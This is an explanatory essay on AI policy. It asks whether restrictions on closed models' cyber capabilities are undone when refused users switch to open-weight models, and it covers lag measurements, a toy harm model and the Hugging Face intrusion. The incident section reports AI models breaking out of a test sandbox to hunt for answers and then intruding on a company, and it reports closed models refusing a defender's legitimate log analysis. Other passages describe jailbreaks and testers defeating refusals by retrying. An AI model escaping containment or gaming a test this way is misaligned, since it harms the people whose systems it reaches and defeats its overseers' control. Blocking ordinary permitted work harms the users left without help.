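# How far open-weight AI models lag the frontier, and whether that lag decides the displacement argument against restrictions

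## What is displacement, and what is the gap between frontier and open-weight models?

A large language model is a program that produces text, computer code and commands for other software. What it can do depends on its weights, or parameters, the billions of numbers that its developer sets by training. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. A *closed model* is one whose weights stay private, so people can use it only through a service run by its developer or a partner company. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models are closed. The leading open-weight models of 2026 come mostly from Chinese companies: GLM from Z.ai (called Zhipu AI in some reports), Kimi from Moonshot AI, and DeepSeek's models. People often call these models "open-source". But a fully open-source model also includes its training data and code, as the Cato Institute's *Open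 Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* points out. Open-weight releases leave those out.

The *frontier* is the highest capability that any model has reached at a given date, including models that the public cannot use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, has tracked their cyber capabilities since 2023. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, reports that the most capable models were closed throughout that period. The distance between closed and open-weight models can be measured as a *lag*, the time between a closed model first reaching some level and an open-weight model reaching it, or as a *score gap*, the difference between the best closed and the best open-weight model on the same day. The lag is currently a matter of months. Mozilla estimated three to six in September 2026, and Tom's Hardware's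 *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put it at possibly nine by November.

This gap matters for policy as well as for software buyers. Developers of closed models have begun to restrict access to abilities they consider dangerous, especially finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Critics argue that these restrictions achieve nothing because the people turned away will use an open-weight model instead.

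### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A closed model runs on computers that its provider controls. Because every request and answer passes through them, the provider can log the traffic, scan it with a second program for signs of misuse, block what that program flags, and close the accounts of users who keep trying. It can also fix weaknesses in the safeguards when someone finds them, or switch the model off. Anthropic did the latter in June 2026, after the US government barred foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not tell Americans from foreigners, as Schneier on Security's *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* (2026) explains, so it shut both models off for everyone.

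The publisher of a weights file has none of these controls. Users run the model on private machines, so the publisher can't see their questions or the model's answers and has no account to close. A developer can supply monitoring tools with the weights, and well-meaning users may want them, but anyone who runs the model can trivially turn them off, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). Users can also remove the safeguards inside the model, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) rates as much easier with open-weight models than with closed ones.

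The publisher also cannot take the file back, because other people hold copies and can pass them on. Both camps agree on this. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter in favour of open weights, concedes that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. More than 270 companies and organisations had backed the letter by early August.

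The contrast is less sharp in practice. An open-weight model can also run on a hosted service, where the host has the same controls as any closed provider. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* notes that Z.ai can guard its own service, but that this protection ends when a user runs the weights at home. It also reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (ways of wording a request that defeat a model's refusals across many subjects) in two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A closed developer can patch these jailbreaks, but they keep working until it does. Open weights are free to download, but running the largest models takes a great deal of computing power and some expertise, which is why the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) locates the risk of their misuse mainly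 with well-resourced actors.

### What counts as a restriction

A *restriction* is any measure a developer or government uses to keep some users from a capability of a closed model. The *restricted capability* is the ability the measure is meant to deny, such as building a working software exploit. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes access to models as a spectrum that runs from systems a company keeps for its own staff, through hosted use, to the release of weights, data and code together. Restrictions stop people at different points on this spectrum.

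The strictest restriction is to withhold a model from the general public. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 because the model was so good at finding security vulnerabilities, as Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* recounts.

Vetted access restricts a model to approved users. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives vetted organisations early use of the company's cyber models to find and repair flaws, but never gives them the weights. Governments can also decide who gets access. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes how the US government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 again in late June, but only to selected American companies and agencies.

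Refusals and filters block particular requests while leaving the model open to the public. A refusal is the model itself declining, as its developer trained it to, while a filter is a separate program that intercepts the exchange. Fable 5, which Anthropic describes as having stronger safeguards than Mythos 5, has been available worldwide since 1 July. When it was first released in June, requests that triggered one of its filters went to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*.

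These measures exclude different people. Vetting screens users by who they are, while a filter mostly screens the content of their requests, so it blocks a hospital's security team and an extortionist alike if they send similar text. A filter can therefore block much more than the restricted capability it is meant to block.

### The displacement argument

*Displacement* occurs when users refused by a restricted closed model switch to a less safeguarded open-weight model. According to the displacement argument, if an open-weight model can do a task that a closed model refuses, people who want the task done will switch to the open-weight model, where no company can stop them. The refusal would then prevent nothing, while honest users would lose time or go without.

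Some evidence supports the "less safeguarded" part of the definition. SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risk, tested the open-weight GLM-5.2 on tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology (work that could serve medicine or weapons). The Next Web reports that the model refused none of them, whereas the closed Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish its cyber benchmark.

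The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 prompted many published versions of the displacement argument. The government had acted on reports that somebody had found a way round Fable's cyber safeguards. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, led an open letter asking the Commerce Secretary and the National Cyber Director to lift the order. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports that the signatories included security executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos. They argued that the order hurt defenders more than attackers. They did not deny that Mythos-class models can find vulnerabilities and write working exploits. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reports that they said other models can do this too, naming GPT-5.5, Opus, Sonnet and Kimi 2.7, and that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the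 best American ones.

Only Kimi is an open-weight model among those four. The others are closed, so their providers can monitor use, filter content and ban users. A user who moves from Fable to GPT-5.5 has changed suppliers, which is a fair objection to an order aimed at one company. But this is not displacement, and it would not show that restrictions on closed models in general are futile. That claim depends on whether users can switch to open-weight models instead.

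Others made the case more broadly. Nozomi Networks chief executive Edgard Capdevielle told SC Media that restricting access to advanced AI "does not reduce cyber risk", since adversaries should be presumed to have frontier models or "prior ones that are almost as powerful". Schneier on Security attributed the problem to the general rise in AI capability rather than to any one model. The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* reports that Z.ai, which launched GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after the government's order, made a commercial argument, citing the ban as evidence that customers could not rely on American models. Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the security firm Veracode, was more careful than most. In *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What*, he asked whether a specific restriction "meaningfully reduces that risk" or mainly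 slows people down, and the answer could differ between restrictions.

Several people and organizations resist the conclusion. AISI treats the lag as time to prepare, because defenders who can use the best closed models can act before similar abilities may become available without the same safeguards. If that is right, a restriction that open-weight models undo after six months has still given defenders six months. Stamos reasoned similarly in April, when he told Platformer for *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* that Project Glasswing was "a big deal, and really necessary" because open-weight models would catch up in bug finding in about six months. I see no contradiction with his June letter, because Glasswing gave defenders early access to the model and the June order took that access away.

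The lag was the same length in both cases, but it was a reason for one restriction and against another, depending on who had access in the meantime.

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI raises a different objection. "The frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk," he told reporters, meaning that a slightly weaker model without safeguards may do more harm than a stronger one that has them. He also doubts that defenders gain as much from open models as attackers do, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. He concludes that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

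Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes a related position in a statement Anthropic published in late July. He denies that broad access necessarily favours defenders. In biology, for example, he says a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while the defence would take years. He wants mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, tighter controls on chips, and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation (training one model on another's outputs), but not a ban on open-weight models. Neither man disputes that an open-weight model could undo a restriction, but they see that as a reason to look harder at what developers release, whereas Stamos and Capdevielle see it as a reason to lift the restriction. Amodei's company sells closed models, and some of the most vocal advocates on the other side make their living from open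 ones.

### Hugging Face, July 2026

The case that both camps cite most often is an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and datasets. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes the intruder as an autonomous AI agent system. The intruder uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes datasets. It then collected passwords and access keys and, over a weekend, moved into several of the company's internal computer clusters.

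Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion, leaving its staff with a log of more than 17,000 events. They wanted language models to reconstruct the sequence of events, list the credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. This required submitting large volumes of real attack commands and exploit code. The team first tried closed frontier models through their commercial interfaces, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The company wrote that those safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and finished in hours what would usually take days. The attacker's data and the stolen credentials stayed on those servers during this analysis.

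A fuller report on 27 July named the closed models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work", according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI (2026) had already disclosed on 21 July that its own models were responsible for the attack. During a hacking test called ExploitGym, they broke out of their isolated environment and looked for the answers in Hugging Face's datasets. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype.

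Advocates of open models immediately used the episode to argue their case. In *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, Forlini (2026) quotes David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI and crypto czar, as writing that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue". Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission". The letter *When Guardrails Go Wrong* presented the episode as a reversal of the closed developers' story, with a closed model as the attacker and an open one as the rescuer. Hugging Face was more restrained in its first disclosure, calling the experience "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advising defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an incident.

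Displacement in the strict sense did happen here, because closed models refused a user who then completed the job with an open-weight model. But the user was a defender, and the job was reading and sorting a log. Hugging Face reports that GLM-5.2 was good enough for that, but compares it with the usual pace of such investigations, not with what Opus or Fable would have produced if they had helped. Cyber safeguards are not meant to stop people from reading logs, but they blocked this work because the text of an attack looks much the same whether someone is studying it or planning to use it.

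The episode provides less evidence about attackers. The models that broke in were closed models that their own developer was testing, so no refused attacker turned to an open-weight model, and nobody learned whether one could have managed the intrusion. An attacker refused by Fable needs an undiscovered flaw and code to exploit it, which may be a good deal harder to produce than an account of what an intruder did. The episode doesn't show whether GLM-5.2 or any other open-weight model could have done this harder work, which the restriction existed to prevent.

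## Why does the argument turn on what open-weight models can do?

An attacker whom Fable turns away gains nothing from an open-weight model that can't find the flaw or write the exploit. The displacement argument therefore needs more than people who are willing to switch. Written out, it has three premises:

1. *Switching.* People whom a closed model refuses move to an open-weight model.
2. *Capability.* The open-weight model supplies the restricted capability about as well as the closed model would have.
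3. *Oversight.* Use of the open-weight model is less safeguarded than use of the closed model would have been.

If all three are true, the restriction prevents little, because the misuse continues elsewhere. It may also do harm by moving misuse from a service where a provider might have caught it to a private machine where nobody will.

The oversight premise has the most evidence behind it. Users of open weights can escape monitoring and remove a model's refusals. In AISI's July 2026 comparison, DeepSeek V4-Pro declined some hacking tasks, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a program works without its source code), but the testers got past the refusals by trying a few more times, without having to remove them. But the premise is a comparison, so it also depends on how good the closed model's safeguards are. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani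 and colleagues (2024) warn against assuming that closed release is intrinsically safer, and want evaluators to examine closed models' safeguards too.

There is much less evidence about whether users refused by one model switch to another. AISI measured what the models can do and compared their prices, but not how many users switch. At developers' advertised rates for their own services, one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Price is therefore unlikely to deter many people. These prices are for hosted use, though, and a misuser who wants privacy still needs the hardware and skill to run a very large model.

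Even if we generously grant the critics that every refused user switches to an open-weight model and that nobody monitors any of them, the restriction's effect still depends on how capable that model is.

An open-weight model may already match the closed model. Making sexual images of real people without their consent was an example in early 2024. Kapoor and colleagues reported that people had used open image models to make vast numbers of these images, that users could adapt the models to depict a particular person, and that many of the best-known models ran on a phone or a laptop. A closed image generator that refuses such requests probably prevents few of them from being made.

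If the open-weight model instead falls well short, a refused user who switches to it gets an unmonitored tool that can't do the job. The lack of monitoring then matters little, and the restriction works even if every refused user switches.

The hardest case to judge is an open-weight model that supplies only part of the capability. A cyberattack has several steps, and a model might find a flaw but fail to write a reliable exploit for it. That may be nearly as good as the whole capability for an expert who can write the exploit by hand, but a novice may get nothing from it. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, allowed for this difference in its July 2024 report to the president, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The report includes a sample template for tracking weapons risks, in which evaluators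 ask how much training a person needs before a model can help them build a weapon, from a doctorate down to what an average adult knows. An open-weight model that helps only people with doctorates would undo a restriction for them but leave it intact for everyone else.

### Marginal risk

The capability premise rests on what people in this debate call *marginal risk*, the risk that a model adds to what would exist without it. Kapoor and 24 colleagues turned this idea into a method for judging open models. Some of them work for Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla AI, which have an interest in openness. They wanted to stop people from blaming open models for dangers that already existed. If a language model recites facts about a pathogen that anyone can read on Wikipedia, publishing its weights adds little danger.

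Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. An evaluator names the threat and the people behind it, describes the risk without open models, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily defences could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six could not show on their own that open models had added to the risk, though Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't make them wrong.

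Kapoor and colleagues asked how much risk an open model adds when closed models and search engines already exist. Critics of restrictions who make the displacement argument reverse the comparison and ask how much risk an unrestricted closed model would add when open-weight models already exist. If it would add hardly any, restricting it does little to reduce risk.

The two comparisons become circular if used carelessly. The publisher of an open-weight model points to a closed model that can do the same things, the closed model's developer points to the open-weight model, and each concludes that its own release is harmless. NTIA adopts marginal risk as its standard in *Background*, the chapter of its 2024 report that explains its method, but rejects this use of it. The agency says that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model, and that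 risks from open and closed models both need managing.

NTIA also says a risk is marginal only if it is greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than with other technologies such as search engines, and additional to what the weights already in circulation make possible. The last condition matters most here. NTIA reasons that because nobody can recall released weights, restrictions on them work best before a capability appears in an open-weight model. A restriction on a closed model faces the same limit, since it can't deny people what they have already downloaded.

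In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues applied their method to software that finds security flaws automatically, and judged the marginal risk of open models to be low. They knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models, but a judgement from 2024 is weak evidence about the models of 2026. It also depended on their stated assumption that defenders would continue to have better access than attackers to the best tools. That assumption failed for at least Hugging Face's investigators when closed providers' filters blocked them.

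### A toy model

A little arithmetic shows how much depends on capability. The model below is an illustration, and every number in it is invented.

Suppose that a closed model has a dangerous capability and its developer must decide whether to restrict it. If misusers had the capability with nobody checking them, they would do harm *h* each month. The provider would have stopped a share *d* of this misuse on its own service, so leaving the capability available costs (1 − *d*)·*h* a month. If the developer restricts it, a share *s* of the misusers switch to an open-weight model and the rest give up. The open-weight model gives those who switch a fraction *q* of the ability, and nobody stops them, so they do harm *s*·*q*·*h* a month. The benefit of the restriction is the difference between the two. Over a lag of *L* months it comes to:

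benefit = *L* · *h* · [(1 − *d*) − *s* · *q*]

Let *h* be 10, *L* 6 months, *d* 0.3 and *s* 0.8. Without the restriction, misusers do harm of 7 a month. The harm with the restriction depends on *q*:

| Fraction of the ability the open-weight model supplies (*q*) | Monthly harm without the restriction | Monthly harm with the restriction | Benefit over six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 0 | +42 |
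| 0.25 | 7 | 2 | +30 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 4 | +18 |
| 0.875 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 1 | 7 | 8 | −6 |

When *q* is 0.25, four in five misusers switch and the restriction still prevents most of the harm. When *q* is 1, the restriction does net harm. It makes a fifth of the misusers give up, but it loses the provider's chance to catch three-tenths of the misuse, which is worth more. Break-even comes at 0.7 ÷ 0.8, or 0.875, so with these numbers an open-weight model has to be very nearly as good as the closed one before the restriction becomes pointless. (Strictly, when *q* is 1 there is no lag left, and the six months are just a period for comparison.)

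After month *L*, an open-weight model has reached the same level, so *q* is 1. A restriction that prevented 5 units of harm a month when *q* was 0.25 now adds 1 unit a month. If the developer lifts the restriction at that point and goes back to monitoring, it keeps the gain of 30 units. If it leaves the restriction in place, the losses cancel the gain after another 30 months. A developer can therefore be right to impose a restriction that is wrong a year later.

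*L* determines how long the benefit lasts, and *q* determines how large it is each month. An open-weight model six months behind might supply nearly all of a capability if closed models improved slowly over those months, or almost none of it if they improved suddenly. AISI reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it has seen since it began testing. After such a jump, a model six months behind can be far less capable. The lag runs from when the closed model first reaches the capability, not from when its developer restricts it, so a developer that waits three months of a six-month lag can gain only the remaining three months' benefit.

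The −6 in the last row is somewhat doubtful because the formula assumes that, without a restriction, all the misusers stay with the closed model, where the provider catches some of them. If an equally good, unmonitored open-weight model is available, a careful misuser has good reason to use it already. Suppose that the 80 percent who are able to switch do so whether or not the closed model refuses them. They then do 8 units of harm a month either way. The other 20 percent do 1.4 units a month if they can use the closed model and none if they can't, so the restriction prevents 1.4 units a month, or about 8 over six months. The claim that restrictions make things worse therefore requires misusers careless enough to stay on a monitored service until it turns them away, and some probably are. The milder claim, that a restriction achieves little once open-weight models have caught up, doesn't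 depend on such misusers.

The result also depends on *d*, the share of misuse that the provider would have stopped. Kapoor and colleagues note that looking for security flaws is not necessarily misuse. If a provider can't distinguish legitimate searches from misuse at all, *d* is zero, there is no oversight to lose, and the benefit with *q* at 1 becomes +12. A provider that is bad at recognising misuse therefore has a stronger reason to restrict the capability altogether, but it will also turn away more honest users because it can't recognise them either.

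The toy model's most important simplification is that it treats *q* as a single number. Evaluators have only test scores, and these don't measure what fraction of an ability a model has. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes a model's performance, which researchers can measure directly and which rises smoothly, from its capabilities, the real problems it can solve, which may appear abruptly. A model that scores 90% as high as the leader might therefore have all of a dangerous capability or none of it.

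### Why the gap closes, and what the time is for

In the toy model *q* jumps to 1 at the end of the lag. Pilz and colleagues explain why open-weight developers can be expected to catch up at all. A developer spends money on computation to train a model. How good the resulting model is depends on how much computation each dollar buys and on how much performance the developer's methods get out of that computation. In their notation,

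*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

where *i* is the investment in dollars, *f*ₕ converts dollars into computing operations, *f*ₐ converts operations into performance, and *p* is the performance. Better chips improve *f*ₕ and better algorithms improve *f*ₐ.

The cost of reaching a given level of performance therefore falls, which Pilz and colleagues call the *access effect*. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Any given budget also buys better performance than before, which they call the *performance effect*. The biggest spenders reach a new capability first, followed by developers with moderate budgets and then individuals. By the time these others reach it, the biggest spenders have usually moved further ahead.

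This account concerns who can afford to train a model, but open weights give everyone else access sooner. A criminal gang that can't afford the training only has to wait until a developer that can afford it publishes the weights. Pilz and colleagues therefore urge leading developers to give weights only to responsible researchers.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes between policies aimed at the frontier, wherever it happens to be, and policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack the US power grid. Reaching the frontier stays expensive, but a fixed capability keeps getting cheaper. Toner observes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later. Displacement depends on fixed capabilities, so open-weight models could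 always trail the frontier and still undo a restriction once they passed the capability level it covers.

Toner compares this with an imagined world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking until the traces in a large plot of land were enough. Inspectors would have to watch more and more people, and would still miss some. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that actual nuclear controls were enormously costly but at least somewhat enforceable, because weapons depend on enriched uranium.

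She concludes that trying to stop a dangerous capability from ever spreading is the wrong goal, because it would fail and would require intrusive controls. She proposes treating the gap between frontier models and widely available ones as an *adaptation buffer*, a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. For cybersecurity, she suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure and building the best new models into defensive software before attackers have equivalent ones. For biology, she suggests measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. She offers these as sketches, since she is not an expert in either field.

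Others have described much the same interval under different names. Pilz and colleagues write of a "critical period" between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious actors. NTIA uses the term "policymaking runway" for the time open-weight models take to match a closed model's new capability, and recommended that the US government measure it. In *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, another chapter of its report, NTIA treats the leading closed models as an early sign of what open ones will do "within months or years".

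AISI's "preparation time" is narrower because it is time for defenders with access to the most capable closed systems. Defenders who are refused access have only the warning. Toner's buffer is wider because it opens once people can clearly foresee a capability, which may be before any model has it. She therefore recommends better forecasting as well as limited efforts to delay the capability's spread. When she wrote, she thought the buffer had already opened for models that could help novices create known pathogens.

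### Is the gap really the crux?

The gap matters less if another factor determines whether a restriction succeeds or fails. One such factor may be the harm to honest users, which the toy model leaves out. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, object that limiting the spread of AI systems impedes beneficial uses along with harmful ones. A filter that blocks a security team does so however capable open-weight models are. If that harm is great enough, it is a reason to drop the restriction even without the displacement argument.

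The gap also affects how much a restriction harms honest users. Suppose the capability is worth 4 units a month to them, and they all switch to an open-weight model when a filter blocks them. With *q* at 0.25, they lose three-quarters of that value, or 3 units, while the restriction prevents 5 units of harm. With *q* at 1, they lose only the effort of switching. A wide gap therefore makes a restriction more effective against misusers but also more harmful to honest users. Hugging Face seems to have lost little, because GLM-5.2 was good enough to analyse its logs. If GLM-5.2 hadn't been able to do the work, the same refusal would have hurt the company much more. Vetted access can reduce these losses without helping misusers, if the vetting is quick enough for someone in the middle of an incident.

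Displacement could also fail because few misusers switch. If *s* is 0.2 and the open-weight model is as good as the closed one, the toy model gives a benefit of +30, the same as when four in five switched to a model with a quarter of the ability, because *s* and *q* affect the result only through their product. If *s* is below 0.7, with *d* still at 0.3, the restriction does no net harm however good the open-weight model is. Someone who thinks that most misusers are lazy or unskilled can therefore defend restrictions without believing that open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

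A low rate of switching is hard to rely on for two reasons. The value of *s* depends partly on *q*, because people are more willing to learn an awkward tool when it works well. It also has to measure the share of harm, not the share of people. If the fifth of misusers who switch would have done four-fifths of the damage, *s* is 0.8. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* focuses most on well-resourced actors, whom the cost of hardware is least likely to stop. So a low rate of switching better supports a restriction aimed at crude, common misuse than one aimed at a few capable attackers.

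A refused user may also try another closed model first, such as one of those the security executives named in their letter about Fable. Suppose 80 percent of misusers move to a rival closed model with the same ability and detection rate. The restriction then prevents only 1.4 units of harm a month, however weak the open-weight models are. For a company acting alone, the relevant gap is between its model and the best model anyone else will provide, open or closed.

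This objection is weaker against restrictions in general, because a rival provider can adopt the same restriction later, voluntarily or by law. Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities to appear first at the few developers who spend most on training, so joint action is conceivable, at least early on. But no such agreement can recall weights that people have already downloaded. If every closed provider imposed the restriction, open-weight models would be the main substitute left, and how far they lag the frontier would again determine how much the restriction achieved.

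The last objection is that a lag only delays harm. The 30 units count as prevented in the toy model, but an extortionist who can't get a working exploit in March may wait until September. If every postponed attack eventually happens and nobody has prepared for it, the restriction has prevented nothing.

Toner and AISI value the delay because it gives defenders time to prepare. A company that repairs a flaw in April is safe from an exploit for that flaw in September. If preparation halves the damage from the postponed attacks, the restriction prevents 15 of the 30 units. Toner favours limited delay for this reason, and approves of the current pattern in which frontier models stay private and open equivalents follow months or years later. Bernardi and colleagues also recommend adaptation, which they define as reducing the harm that a given capability does once it has spread to a given extent.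 They add that controlling the spread becomes less feasible as more developers build advanced AI, so society will have to rely more on adaptation.

The value of a delay therefore depends on what defenders do with it. Toner admits that the buffer could be too short or the necessary changes too hard to make. She also says new techniques might suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. In the toy model, *q* would then rise without anyone releasing new weights.

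Preparation also works better in some fields than in others. Pilz and colleagues think that defenders with the strongest models could find software vulnerabilities before people with weaker models exploit them. They doubt that the same holds in biology, where even a very good model for predicting proteins might not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a slightly worse one. A lag of a few months might not make anyone much safer in that case. They want governments to prepare ways to limit the spread of capabilities that favour the attacker this strongly, which would include restricting the release of open weights. But NTIA pointed out in 2024 that US restrictions would not remove the risk if other countries able to build such models did not also restrict their weights.

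## What does "months behind" measure?

The toy model treated the lag, *L*, as known, but the figures published in 2026 range from about two months to about nine. Some of that spread comes from evaluators looking at different models, but much of it comes from their methods. When DeepSeek V4-Pro came out in April 2026, it scored level with a closed model barely two months old on one index, while a US government testing body estimated that it was about eight months behind.

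### Two distances on one chart

Imagine a chart with dates along the bottom and capability up the side. One line follows the best closed model and a lower line follows the best open-weight model. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines, and the score gap is the vertical distance. If the frontier gained *v* points a month over the period by which open models trail it, then

score gap = lag × *v*

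One distance can therefore grow while the other shrinks when the frontier changes speed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the frontier starts at 100, gains 1 point a month for a year, and then gains 3 points a month for another year.

| Month | Frontier score | Best open-weight score | Score gap | Month when the frontier reached the open-weight score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 112 | 106 | 6 points | 6 | 6 months |
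| 24 | 148 | 136 | 12 points | 20 | 4 months |

During the second year the lag fell by a third but the score gap doubled, so this table can support both the claim that open models are catching up and the claim that they are falling behind. In the toy model the lag is *L*, while the score gap is relevant to *q*, the share of the ability that open models supply. A shorter lag therefore doesn't by itself make restrictions less useful.

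### Epoch's daily comparison

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, measured the lag in May 2026 with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score. The index combines around 40 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), according to *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scores 158.

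Epoch calculated a lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, then averaged the results. For each day, it took the open-weight model with the highest ECI so far and found the latest date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. The lag is the time from that date to the day being measured.

Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6, between GPT-5's 150.0 and Gemini 3 Pro's 153.5. If we ignore statistical uncertainty and treat GPT-5 as the frontier until Gemini 3 Pro came out on 18 November 2025, the frontier was last no better than Kimi K2.6 on 17 November, so the lag is five months. But GPT-5 came out on 7 August, so Kimi K2.6 passed it more than eight months after its release. Both figures are right, because the frontier rises in steps and the lag can be measured from the end of GPT-5's time at the frontier or from its start. A developer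 that had restricted an ability new in GPT-5 would care about the eight-month figure.

Because ECI scores are estimates, Epoch compares an open-weight model with an earlier frontier model across many bootstrap samples. Each sample is a set of benchmark results drawn at random from the full set, with repeats allowed, so some results appear more than once and others drop out. Epoch recalculates every model's ECI from each sample, and counts the open-weight model as having caught up if it scores higher than the frontier model in at least 5 percent of the samples.

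Epoch compares Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 within the same sample, because a redraw that raises one model's score may raise the other's too. Their separate error ranges overlap, at 148 to 159 for Kimi K2.6 and 155 to 166 for GPT-5.5, but the overlap alone doesn't show whether Kimi K2.6 ever scores higher than GPT-5.5 on the same set of results.

By this method the average lag was four months. With the same data, it rises to six months if the open-weight model's best-estimate score has to be strictly higher than the closed model's.

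The 5 percent rule is lenient toward open models, since one that loses in 94 samples out of 100 still counts as having caught up. Some tolerance is sensible, because a misuser would hardly notice a small shortfall. In an earlier estimate, from October 2025, Epoch AI counted DeepSeek-V2 as having caught up with GPT-4 although it scored one point lower, 125 to 126. But the tolerance in Epoch's rule depends on how noisy the scores are, not on how large a shortfall a misuser could accept. An open model with few benchmark results has an uncertain score, so it can more easily win 5 percent of the samples, and testing it less could therefore shorten the measured lag.

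Missing results can also make the measured lag longer. Epoch's May table lists DeepSeek V4-Pro, which came out on 24 April, without an ECI score, so it couldn't count as the best open model. In October, Epoch warned of the same problem with two other models, which it expected to improve on the best open model at the time.

The average score gap in the May estimate was 8 points, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 7 to 11. In October it was 7 points, which Epoch compared to the gap between o3 and GPT-5. These figures are not directly comparable because the size of a point changed between editions. The May edition scores o3 at 147.3 and GPT-5 at 150.0, less than 3 points apart. The method for calculating the lag also changed, from averaging horizontal distances over score levels in October to averaging over days in May.

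### CAISI's exam model

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that judged V4-Pro to be eight months behind, borrows a method from exam design called item response theory. Examiners use it to estimate students' ability and questions' difficulty together, from the record of right and wrong answers. CAISI treats AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. Each model has a capability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability

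*p* = σ(θ − δ), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*x*))

A model whose capability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. The odds of success, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, equal *e*^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, δ cancels out of the ratio of their odds, so the ratio depends only on the difference between their capabilities. CAISI scales capability so that a 400-point increase multiplies the odds by ten.

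In its May evaluation, CAISI (2026) put GPT-5.5 at 1260 and DeepSeek V4-Pro at 800. The difference is 460 points, and 10^(460/400) is about 14, so GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving any given task. What that means in practice depends on how hard the task is:

| Chance that V4-Pro solves the task | Chance that GPT-5.5 solves it |
|---|---|
| 90% | 99% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 1% | 12% |

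V4-Pro is a nearly perfect substitute on the easiest of these tasks, but on the hardest it succeeds about a twelfth as often as the model it would replace. A single score gap can therefore mean a high *q* for easy work and a low *q* for the hard work that restrictions mostly target.

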